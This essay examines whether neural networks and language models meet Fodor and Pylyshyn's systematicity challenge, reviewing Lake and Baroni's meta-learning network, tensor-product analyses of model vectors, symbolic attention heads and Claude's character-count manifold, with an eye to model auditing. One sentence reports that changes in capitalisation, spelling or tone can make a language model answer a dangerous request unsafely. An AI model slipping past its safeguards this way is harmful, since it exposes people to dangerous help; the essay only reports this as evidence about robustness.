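The second premise, that systematicity needs an explanation, is the easiest to overlook. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates it with a language of only four sentences: $aRa$, $aRb$, $bRa$ and $bRb$. We can read $a$ as Ann, $b$ as Bill and $R$ as "sees".

One mind might store the language as a list of four sentences, each with its meaning. Another might store two names, one relation and a rule that any name can go on either side of the relation. Both minds understand all four sentences, so no test within the language can tell them apart.

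Now suppose that every mind we meet has all four sentences. If minds use lists, this is hard to explain, because each entry can be present or missing, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible lists, and nothing about lists makes the complete one more likely. If minds instead know the relation and the rule and build sentences from names, there are only four possibilities. A mind that knows both names has all four sentences, one that knows only the name Ann has aRa, one that knows only the name Bill has bRb, and one that knows neither has none, so no such mind could have aRb without bRa.

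The two minds also differ when they learn a third name. The one with the list has to add five new sentences to it, while the one with the rule can form all five at once.

Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that a list may be the most efficient way to implement such a small language, but argue that this doesn't explain why the list is complete. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated that a connectionist might simply stipulate that every network with a node for aRb also has one for bRa. They replied that the connectionist would still have to explain what mechanism enforces this.

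### Objections to the premises

Some critics deny that people are as systematic as the first premise claims. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people's knowledge of the world interferes when they judge whether an argument is logically valid, as it does for language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves admit exceptions such as idioms, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

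Defenders of the premise distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the premise harder to test, because one can attribute almost any failure to circumstances. People can also use it to excuse a network's mistakes. An auditor has to predict what a model will do, so a failure counts against the model whether it reflects missing competence or poor performance.

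The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa attacked the third premise. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin et al., 2026) sets out his argument. Suppose a machine builds sentences from names and verbs, and its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not "Mary loves John", "Jane loves John" or "Jane loves Mary". The meanings of its sentences depend on their parts and how those parts are arranged. Even so, the machine can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Allowing sentences inside sentences would guarantee that a machine that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, but not that it can swap John and Mary.

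A classicist could add the assumption that the grammar has no such gaps. Aizawa compared adding assumptions like this to Ptolemy's astronomy, in which everything circles the Earth. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun, and Ptolemy could explain this only by separately assuming that their circles stay lined up with the Sun. Copernicus needed no extra assumption, because in his system both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

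Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that classical systems are systematic by default. To block some sentences, a grammar has to divide its names into classes and restrict where each class can go. Gaps therefore make a grammar more complicated, whereas they make a list of sentences shorter.

Aizawa is right that symbols don't guarantee systematicity. Appealing to defaults explains the absence of gaps only if something, such as evolution or learning, favours simple grammars. We can't assume this about a trained network, so an auditor who finds reusable parts for Anna and Bill still has to check that the model's operations accept either name in either position.

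The fourth and fifth premises raise the question of implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks that implement a classical system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a system of mental symbols, it isn't an alternative to such a system.

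Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never given up structured representations and had often tried to build them into networks. The best known attempt is Paul Smolensky's tensor product, which Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected on the grounds that its constituents aren't actually present and so can't cause anything. By the time of *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), supporters had offered many such models as answers to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

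The dilemma is a problem for psychologists who hope networks will provide a new theory of thought, but not for auditors. An auditor would be glad to learn that a model "merely" implements a symbol system, because its steps would then have parts the auditor could identify and check.

### A network that learned to learn rules

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met the challenge with a standard transformer and a special kind of training. Their task uses small artificial languages that translate strings of made-up words into strings of coloured discs. Four words in each language name colours. Three others work like functions that rearrange or repeat the colours around them. In the main test language, the functions are as follows, with English words in place of the made-up ones:

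| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| thrice | repeats the colour before it three times | red thrice → red red red |
| surround | puts the first colour on both sides of the second | red surround blue → red blue red |
| after | swaps what stands on either side of it | red after blue → blue red |

The examples show one colour word only on its own, and the test combines it with the functions. If the examples show "red thrice" but never "blue thrice", a system that represents the rule separately from the colour should still answer "blue blue blue".

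Lake and Baroni called their training method meta-learning for compositionality. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Here each problem was a different artificial language. The network received some translated examples and a new string in a single input, and had to translate the new string. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) counts 100,000 of these training episodes. The weights stayed fixed after training, so the network had to work out each new language from the examples in its input.

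The trained network matched human accuracy on the task, and Millière and Buckner note that it also reproduced characteristic human errors. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, scored only 58 percent. Lake and Baroni called one version of their network, the algebraic model, perfectly systematic.

### What the re-examination found

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the algebraic model on 100 new strings in the same test language. They kept the original examples and ran each string under every assignment of words to colours. The model translated 51 strings correctly under all assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none.

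They looked closely at "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue stands for the held-out colour. The correct answer is "blue blue blue red blue red". The model had succeeded when Lake and Baroni tested nearly the same string, with blue in place of red. On the new string it gave the correct answer under 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46 percent. Another 1,045 answers fit a different way of grouping the words, which the language doesn't strictly allow. Even if we accept those, accuracy is only 70 percent.

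Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their order was causing the trouble. Strict accuracy rose to 64 percent, although a system that had extracted the rules shouldn't depend on the order of the examples. Accuracy also depended on which colour was held out:

| Held-out colour | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
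| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |

Every colour has the same role in the language, so a rule that applied equally to all colours would give the same accuracy in each row. The model's response evidently depended on which colour appeared as well as on its position in the string.

For the same reason, the 24 strings with mixed results are stronger evidence against symbols than the 25 that always failed. A model that consistently applied a wrong rule could fail on a string under every assignment while still treating the colours as interchangeable. Woydt and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which follow from a mistaken assumption, from erratic ones, which are harder to understand or correct.

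Goodale and Mascarenhas then varied how many times "thrice" repeats a colour. In training, every function had produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though it did less well as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. It failed outside the training range even when the examples included the full string with its translation, which it only had to copy.

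The model may have failed above eight simply because the set-up limits outputs to eight colours, as Woydt and colleagues report. That limit can't explain why the model failed to repeat a colour once. It also can't explain a result from Goodale and Mascarenhas, who trained a new model without any rules of length four. This model couldn't reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included rules of lengths three and five. A system with a general rule for repetition would have succeeded at four. A system that represented the number of repetitions as an amount might have succeeded too, because four lies between three and five. The model behaved more as if it had a separate entry for each length.

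Woydt and colleagues examined another version of the network and found a reason to distrust its original scores. Apart from the words and colours used, 179 of the 200 validation episodes had a combination of rules that already occurred in training, so the network could have done well by remembering these combinations and finding the right labels in the examples. When Woydt and colleagues ran every query ten times, the network scored only 41, 52 and 54 percent on its three worst episodes. In the worst, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

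These results refute the claim of perfect systematicity, but they don't show that the network had no general rules. It translated half of the new strings correctly under every assignment, including the held-out colour, which it couldn't have done just by memorising sentences. The network was also built for a single task, so the dispute doesn't settle how large language models work.

### Symbols in the problem, not the mechanism

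Supporters of the network can reply that it only has to be as systematic as people. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that people solving such tasks use shortcuts that depart from the rules, and that networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models do. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what produces systematic behaviour, so imitating people's answers doesn't meet their challenge. They also note that Lake and Baroni gave their human participants only a few complex strings. They expect people would have no trouble repeating a colour four times after seeing it repeated three and five times, but nobody has tested people on the new strings.

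Griffiths and colleagues have a more general reply, based on the levels of analysis proposed by the vision neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes it uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. To explain how birds fly, for example, one can describe the aerodynamics of lift or the birds' feathers and muscles. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols belong to the computational level. Language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and a network trained on them learns to approximate them, perhaps by a process that doesn't use symbols.

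If they are right, behaviour that follows the rules of logic doesn't show that anything inside the system applies those rules. They cite the abilities of ordinary language models as evidence. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have taken such productivity as a sign of symbols, but nobody had designed GPT-2 to use them.

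This reply weakens the argument from behaviour to symbols, but it does not show that networks lack symbols. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks implement them and call for research on the mechanisms to find out. They also acknowledge failures that look piecemeal. For example, a change in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request it would otherwise handle safely.

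An approximation of a symbolic system is less useful to an auditor than the system itself. The rules of arithmetic apply to any whole number of chairs. But if those rules describe only the problem the model learned to solve, they don't show where its approximation fails.

### From tested cases to untested ones

Suppose an auditor gives a model 10,000 word problems about removing chairs, and it solves them all. Whether the auditor should trust it on a new problem depends on whether the model would solve that problem the same way. If the model applies one operation to whatever numbers and objects a problem contains, its successes are evidence about that operation, and so about the new problem. If it has separate procedures for different kinds of problem, the successes are evidence only about the procedures used in the test.

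*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations and warns that most tests examine only behaviour. The paper recommends Robert Hadley's scale. A system is weakly systematic if it handles new combinations of words that stay in familiar positions. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this in clauses inside other clauses. It is strongly systematic if it can use a word in a position where the word never appeared in training, such as using "Mary" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as the subject. Testing for strong systematicity requires knowing the training data, which auditors of large language models rarely do.

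Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Keyon Vafa and others trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map implied by its routes included impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. Its success on ordinary journeys was poor evidence of how it would handle detours.

A failed test can also mislead. Millière and Buckner report that transformers did very badly on a benchmark that requires translating sentences with unfamiliar structures into logical forms. Performance improved significantly when other researchers rewrote the benchmark's logical forms without changing their meaning, so part of the original failure came from the notation.

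Finding the right parts inside a model isn't enough either. Vegner and colleagues discuss a transformer that didn't use the hidden variables behind each task when the task was unfamiliar, even though researchers could decode those variables from it. In the chair problem, an auditor could patch the state that represents Anna into the position that represents Bill and check whether every later step now treats Anna as the person who removed the chairs. The auditor would then repeat the test with other names, objects and sentence structures, since Aizawa's machine shows that a system can work with a part in one position but not in another.

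An analog mechanism can also connect cases. If later layers treat the number of chairs as an amount and respond to it in the same way across a range, a success with 42 is evidence about 43. Whether the mechanism is symbolic or analog, correct answers to the tested problems justify trust in untested ones only if the same mechanism handles both.

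## Symbol structures encoded in vectors

If a transformer uses symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, it has to encode structures with reusable parts in vectors. The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them, but addition ignores order. Suppose a model represents "cats" as (2, 0), "chase" as (1, 1) and "dogs" as (0, 3). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (3, 4). Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its position.

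McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider a model with a separate vector for each combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. This would distinguish the two sentences, but a model with 50,000 words and 20 positions would need a million vectors. Learning cats-as-subject would also teach the model nothing about cats-as-object, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn saw in John-as-lover.

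### Multiplying words by positions

The tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, is a better solution. It uses one vector for each occupant (an item such as "cats") and one for each role (a position such as "subject"). To bind an occupant to a role, we multiply every entry of the occupant's vector by every entry of the role's vector. This gives a table of numbers, the tensor product of the two vectors. The tables for all the pairs then add up to a representation of the whole structure. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, also apply a linear map to the sum:

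$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector of an occupant, $r_i$ is the vector of its role, and $\otimes$ is the tensor product. $W$ turns the table into a vector of the right size, possibly stretching or rotating it, and $b$ shifts the result.

For example, let the letter A be (1, 2) and B be (3, 1), and let the first position be (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Before the linear map, the string AB is

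$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The string BA gives a different table, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row. If both positions had the vector (1, 1), the two strings would give the same table, as they do with plain addition.

To find out which letter comes first in AB, we multiply the table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role "first" and 0 with the role "second". The vector (½, ½) meets both conditions:

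$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the vector for A. Multiplying by (½, −½) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for B. This procedure, called unbinding, is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise it is approximate but can still be very accurate.

The linear map can hide this structure. It could write the table as the list (4, −2, 3, 1) and then mix the entries, so that we couldn't learn anything about a letter or a position from any single number. A later layer could undo the mixing with another matrix multiplication, provided $W$ hadn't discarded the relevant information.

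With this formula, a network that has vectors for both letters and both positions can represent BA if it can represent AB. Such a network resembles the mind in Goodale and Mascarenhas's example that knows two names and a rule for combining them.

### Whether the parts can cause anything

In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a tensor product doesn't really have constituents. A classical machine's rules can act on the "A" inside "A and B" because that A is written on the tape. The table for AB has the entries 4, −2, 3 and 1, and A's vector, (1, 2), isn't among its rows or columns. On their view, A appears only in our calculation of how to build the table, so it isn't present when the network runs and can't cause what the network does.

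We can't tell from the table alone how to take it apart, because it is also the sum of countless other pairs of tables. But the rest of the network could show which pair to use. If a later layer multiplies the table by (½, ½), it gets (1, 2) whenever A comes first, whatever comes second, so the layer's behaviour depends on A.

We could therefore test a network by subtracting A's contribution from its vector, adding the contribution that another letter would have made, and checking whether the network behaves as if its input had contained the new letter. To do this, we need to know the network's occupant and role vectors, but nobody chose those for a trained network.

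### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy and colleagues estimate these vectors with a method they call DISCOVER. Their first example is a network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector.

DISCOVER trains the tensor product formula to imitate the encoder. Training adjusts the occupant vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared difference between the formula's output and the encoder's. The researchers then feed the formula's output to the original decoder, which gets no further training. The approximation succeeds on a list if the decoder writes the entire output correctly.

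The researchers have to decide in advance what the roles are. McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes, which assign these roles to the letters of the list Q M Z C:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Two-way (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Neighbours | edge and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and edge |
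| No positions | present | present | present | present |

With two-way positions, the approximation succeeded on at least 99.98 percent of lists for each of ten trained copies of the reversing network. It did nearly as well with positions counted from the right but poorly with positions counted from the left, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first.

They then tested four kinds of network on copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its start and end. The networks were a multi-layer perceptron, a recurrent network, an ordinary transformer, and a transformer whose decoder can read only one of the encoder's vectors. The last is the most useful test of transformers, because an ordinary transformer can leave each letter at its own position instead of combining them in one vector. With two-way positions, the restricted transformer averaged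 97.3 percent accuracy on reversal, and the other eleven combinations of network and task all averaged above 99 percent.

The formula could easily have failed, because it implies equations that a network need not satisfy. With positions counted from the left, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. The number of roles doesn't explain the good fit, since two-way positions need only 21 roles and did better in every setting than the neighbour scheme, which has 729. The scheme without positions always did badly on these tasks, but it did reasonably well on networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where input order doesn't matter.

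### From letters to language models

To apply DISCOVER to language models, McCoy and colleagues needed a single vector to represent a whole sentence. They chose the vector at the full stop, because the models process text from left to right and the full stop is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They tested seven open-weight models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

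For each model, the researchers trained a separate small transformer, a decoder, to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector. The decoder recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It typically reproduced over 85 percent of word lists and over half of the more complex sentences without error. It also recovered the simple sentences perfectly from DISCOVER's approximations when these used subject, verb and object as the roles. For lists, approximations that used two-way positions worked about as well as the models' own vectors.

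The complex sentences gave two surprising results. Two-way positions did much better than grammatical roles, so the full stop seems to record mainly word order. The reader also did better with the approximations than with the real vectors it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96 percent of sentences from the approximations but only 71 percent from the real vectors.

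McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models hold a noisy version of a structure that the formula defines exactly. They see this as support for Smolensky's limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. However, the formula computes its vector from the sentence, so it can supply words that the model's vector has lost. The higher score suggests that the reader had learned to rely on this kind of structure, but the model's vector may contain only part of it.

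Like a probe, the reader may use information that the language model itself ignores. For GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, McCoy and colleagues therefore left out the reader and replaced the model's own vectors while it worked. They used six tasks from four domains:

- arithmetic with three numbers, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms with four possible conclusions
- computer code, where the model had to predict the output of a short Python program
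- language, where it had to turn sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question

The researchers replaced the vectors for the entire part of the prompt that varied between problems, at all 25 layers. In the most successful scheme, roles described a token's place in the task, such as "second letter of the list x", and each token's vector also encoded the tokens before it. With this scheme, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percent of its normal level on every task. Normal accuracy was 76 percent on syllogisms and at least 94 percent on the other tasks.

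### Editing one part of a structure

These vectors make it possible to run the test that Fodor and McLaughlin's objection calls for. To replace one occupant with another in the same role, we compute

$$E' = E - W(f_{\text{old}} \otimes r) + W(f_{\text{new}} \otimes r)$$

where $E$ is now the model's own vector. McCoy and colleagues ran 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS-20b, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the answer that the edit predicted in 90.3 percent of cases on average. In one type, they changed a number in a problem such as −2 + 3 × −4. Replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time.

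They could also keep the occupant and change its role. If the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the edit subtracts "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds it as an adjective of the object. The model then responds as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the present-tense task, they moved words the other way, from object to subject. This worked for 98 percent of adjectives, 89.2 percent of prepositional phrases and 95.8 percent of relative clauses. Moving a relative clause could also require the model to change the clause's verb from singular to plural.

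In the present-tense task, such edits must have changed more than a word's number in the sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this by comparing "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" with "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, they moved "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it described the librarian. This moved the adjective from a phrase about the subject to the object in the first sentence, and from the object to a phrase about the object in the second. Although the change in position was the same, the edit for each kind of sentence always worked on that kind and never on the other. The separation was less clear for relative clauses, where an edit meant for the other kind of sentence worked up to 61 percent of the time.

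Subtracting one product from the vector and adding another usually has the same effect as rewriting one word. Later layers therefore evidently respond to the parts, which is the causal role an auditor needs to establish. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that the whole vector causes the behaviour, since each edit changes all of its numbers, but that wouldn't explain why the edits usually work like changes to single words. The layers respond less reliably than a classical machine, which would have given the predicted answer every time. The failures could come from errors in DISCOVER's estimates or from the parts being only roughly interchangeable in the model.

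McCoy and colleagues could usually change a word by editing only the vectors at that word's position, but to change its role they also had to edit the vectors of later tokens. An auditor who patches a single position may therefore miss most of the structure.

### Pairings the formula hasn't seen

A good fit doesn't by itself show that the parts are reusable, because DISCOVER can learn a separate vector for each combination of occupant and role. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations from DISCOVER's training. For example, they left out C in third position but included C in other positions and other letters in third position. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the formula should predict the vector for a withheld combination.

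If the network doesn't, the best strategy is to place the familiar letters correctly and put the other $n$ letters in the remaining places at random. This succeeds with probability $1/n!$, or one time in six for three letters. McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on two networks whose encoding they had set. DISCOVER handled new combinations well in the network that used tensor products and failed completely in the network that used an unrelated random vector for each combination.

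In trained networks, the formula did much better than chance for almost all the letter tasks, for all seven language models (though not always at their first layer), and for every task in GPT-OSS-20b except arithmetic. On examples with two new combinations, which the researchers used to tune the method, accuracy was at least 94 percent for the other five tasks but only 43 percent for arithmetic, where chance is 50 percent. This may be partly because there are so few digits, since withholding three from a position leaves only seven to learn from. Still, the evidence for reusable parts is weakest for numbers.

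Even a perfect fit by DISCOVER wouldn't show whether 42 is a label or an amount. DISCOVER learns a vector for each occupant and doesn't restrict how those vectors relate, so the vector for 42 might lie between those for 41 and 43 or far from both. So a model could have a symbolic structure, with roles such as "number of chairs at the start", and fill those roles with amounts. The tensor product formula allows occupants that vary continuously, but McCoy and colleagues have tested only discrete ones.

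A good fit also doesn't identify the scheme the network uses, because the experimenter chooses the roles. For instance, roles that give positions from both ends could fit a network that encodes position only from the left. DISCOVER doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors either. Standard networks don't multiply occupants by roles as the formula does, so they must produce similar vectors some other way.

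Networks with reusable parts can also fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. One explanation is that training shapes the vectors into a systematic pattern only for combinations in the training data.

### A circuit that works on variables

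Fodor and Pylyshyn also required operations that respond to structure, which DISCOVER doesn't look for. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) searched for such operations in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it sequences of three random words that followed one of two rules. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. After two ABA examples, such as "lamp river lamp" and "cloud seven cloud", the model had to complete "piano grass" with "piano". It was right 95 percent of the time, and it couldn't rely on associations between the words because they were random.

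Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that appear to solve the task in stages:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third word of each example look back to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly where the match stood instead of which word it was, so both "lamp" and "cloud" become the variable A.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt read these variables from the examples and predict that the next item is another A.
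3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has the role A in the unfinished line and copy it, which gives "piano".

The main evidence comes from activation patching. Yang and colleagues paired examples like "lamp river lamp" with examples like "river lamp lamp". The third word is the same, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second, so patching between them tests for the variable and not the word. The researchers measured the effect as

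$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

where $f(c)[y]$ is the score the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $c$, the star on $c$ marks the patched run, and $y^*$ is the answer the patch should produce. The effect was large in the early layers at the third word of each example and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the account predicts it. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the unfinished line.

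They also switched off heads in order of their scores, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero for all three groups. When they instead switched off low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them to get the same result.

The variables aren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also somewhat similar when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

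Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked whether the model builds this circuit from the examples in the prompt or already has it. Wessel varied the number of examples from zero to ten in three smaller models. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17 percent with one example to 99 percent with ten. Largely the same heads were involved throughout, and the effect of individual heads increased by as much as eightfold.

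Wessel then copied the activations of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. With one example, accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17 to 88 percent. With no examples, it rose from 1 to 56 percent, although Wessel patched only 16 of the model's 208 heads. Given the same two words, the model repeated the first if the activations came from an ABA prompt and the second if they came from an ABB prompt. So the weights already contain the later stages of the circuit, and the examples supply their input.

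The study also tested how much the induction heads depend on particular words, by copying their activations from prompts that followed the same rule but used entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, with one example and the ABA rule, accuracy reached 83 percent whether or not the words matched. In Gemma 2-2B, different words gave only 69 percent of the improvement that matching words gave, and in Qwen 3-4B only 52 percent. An auditor might therefore find the same circuit in all three models, but a variable nearly independent of particular words only in Llama. The task is very simple, since the answer is always a word to copy, and Wessel leaves open whether more complex reasoning works this way.

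### When networks learn variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on nearly the same task. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. Instead, they kept the two words of the unfinished line in separate subspaces and rotated these subspaces according to the rule, so that the right word ended up in the position that determines the output. A circuit that auditors know from one model may therefore be only partly present in another that solves the same problem.

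Li and Webb tested whether a model relied on variables by averaging the activation at the third word under each rule and adding the difference between the two averages to a new prompt. They then counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. Models trained on 200 examples almost never switched, while those trained on 100,000 or more always did.

In another experiment, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. Even when this applied to every word, the models solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly. But the share of answers that switched fell from 98 percent to nearly zero, which suggests the models had learned which words go with which role. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 words also failed when the test reversed the roles. An auditor who used only ordinary problems would have missed the difference.

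The training data mattered more than the transformer's design. Even a multi-layer perceptron with no attention switched its answer every time when trained on varied enough data. Researchers do not yet know how such a network implements its variables, so this test can detect a variable without showing the mechanism that uses it.

### What transformers can represent

Experiments on trained models show what those models learned. To find out what transformers can do, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues wrote symbolic programs and compiled them into transformers in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). Their programming language is based on production systems, in which each rule writes new values into some variables when other variables have certain values. One program can infer from a single example that "x was V by y" should become "V (y, x)",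 and then apply this template to new material, even meaningless strings.

The compiler translates each program into the queries, keys and values of attention, and then into weights. The compiled network carries out the program exactly, and its designers know what every connection does. The language is Turing universal, so it can express any computation a Turing machine can perform. But the network is a modified transformer with discrete attention. Smolensky and colleagues also note in the 2025 journal version that their results concern what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

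Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that transformers can't support the kind of structure human language requires. Klein sorts formats by the operations they support and by what those operations leave unchanged. A set is sublinear because it has no order, a list is linear because it has one fixed order, and a graph is supralinear because it has richer relations among its parts. Klein holds that human language needs supralinear formats, while the residual stream supports linear ones at best. On this view, transformers may use language by imitating simple automata, which are machines that step through a limited number of states. Klein has archived the paper as a draft and isn't entirely happy with it, but stands by the general argument.

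A model could represent facts about grammar without having states that work like a tree. Klein compares this to a picture of a graph, which may carry the same information as the graph but doesn't support the same operations. The finding that full stops record mainly word order fits Klein's view. The experiment with "popular" counts against it, because moves that looked identical in terms of word order required different edits. Klein could answer that a list can include grammatical labels, such as "adjective of the object", and still be a list.

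A better test would check whether a model can handle a whole clause as a single part. When McCoy and colleagues moved a relative clause, they had to edit many pairs of occupants and roles, so their success doesn't show that the model has a branch it can move as a unit. The compiled transformers don't settle the question either, because a Turing machine can process trees using only a linear tape. Klein accepts that one can build complex formats from simpler ones, but we don't yet know whether trained transformers do this.

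## Quantities encoded as positions on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. Their study is the most detailed evidence that a language model computes with amounts. The amount in this case is the number of characters since the last line break, which is not written in the text.

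Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line length. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

In the study's main example, the maximum line length is 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more, including the space before it and the full stop. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. If the sentence describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

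### From token lengths to a count

Each token's embedding contains information about the token's length, and several attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a running count of characters. One of these heads attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. The amount of attention on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. In effect, the head multiplies this number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

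Other heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so each is most informative about a different range of counts. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The resulting count is approximate. When the researchers trained 150 probes to recognise the counts from 1 to 150, the typical error was about five characters. They attribute this to noise in the model's representation, so the state for 42 characters may be hard to distinguish from the state for 38 or 46.

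### A curve in six dimensions

To see how the model represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual-stream vectors at each count. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions.

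This curve is an example of a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space along which a represented quantity changes. The curve may bend back towards its start, but larger quantities are always farther along it. Position along the curve therefore satisfies Maley's condition that the representing property never reverse direction as the quantity grows.

The similarity between two count vectors doesn't fall steadily as the counts get further apart. Vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and show that it arises when many points share a few dimensions. They simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled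 by all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve with the same pattern. An auditor who used vector similarity to estimate how far apart two counts are could therefore get the distance wrong.

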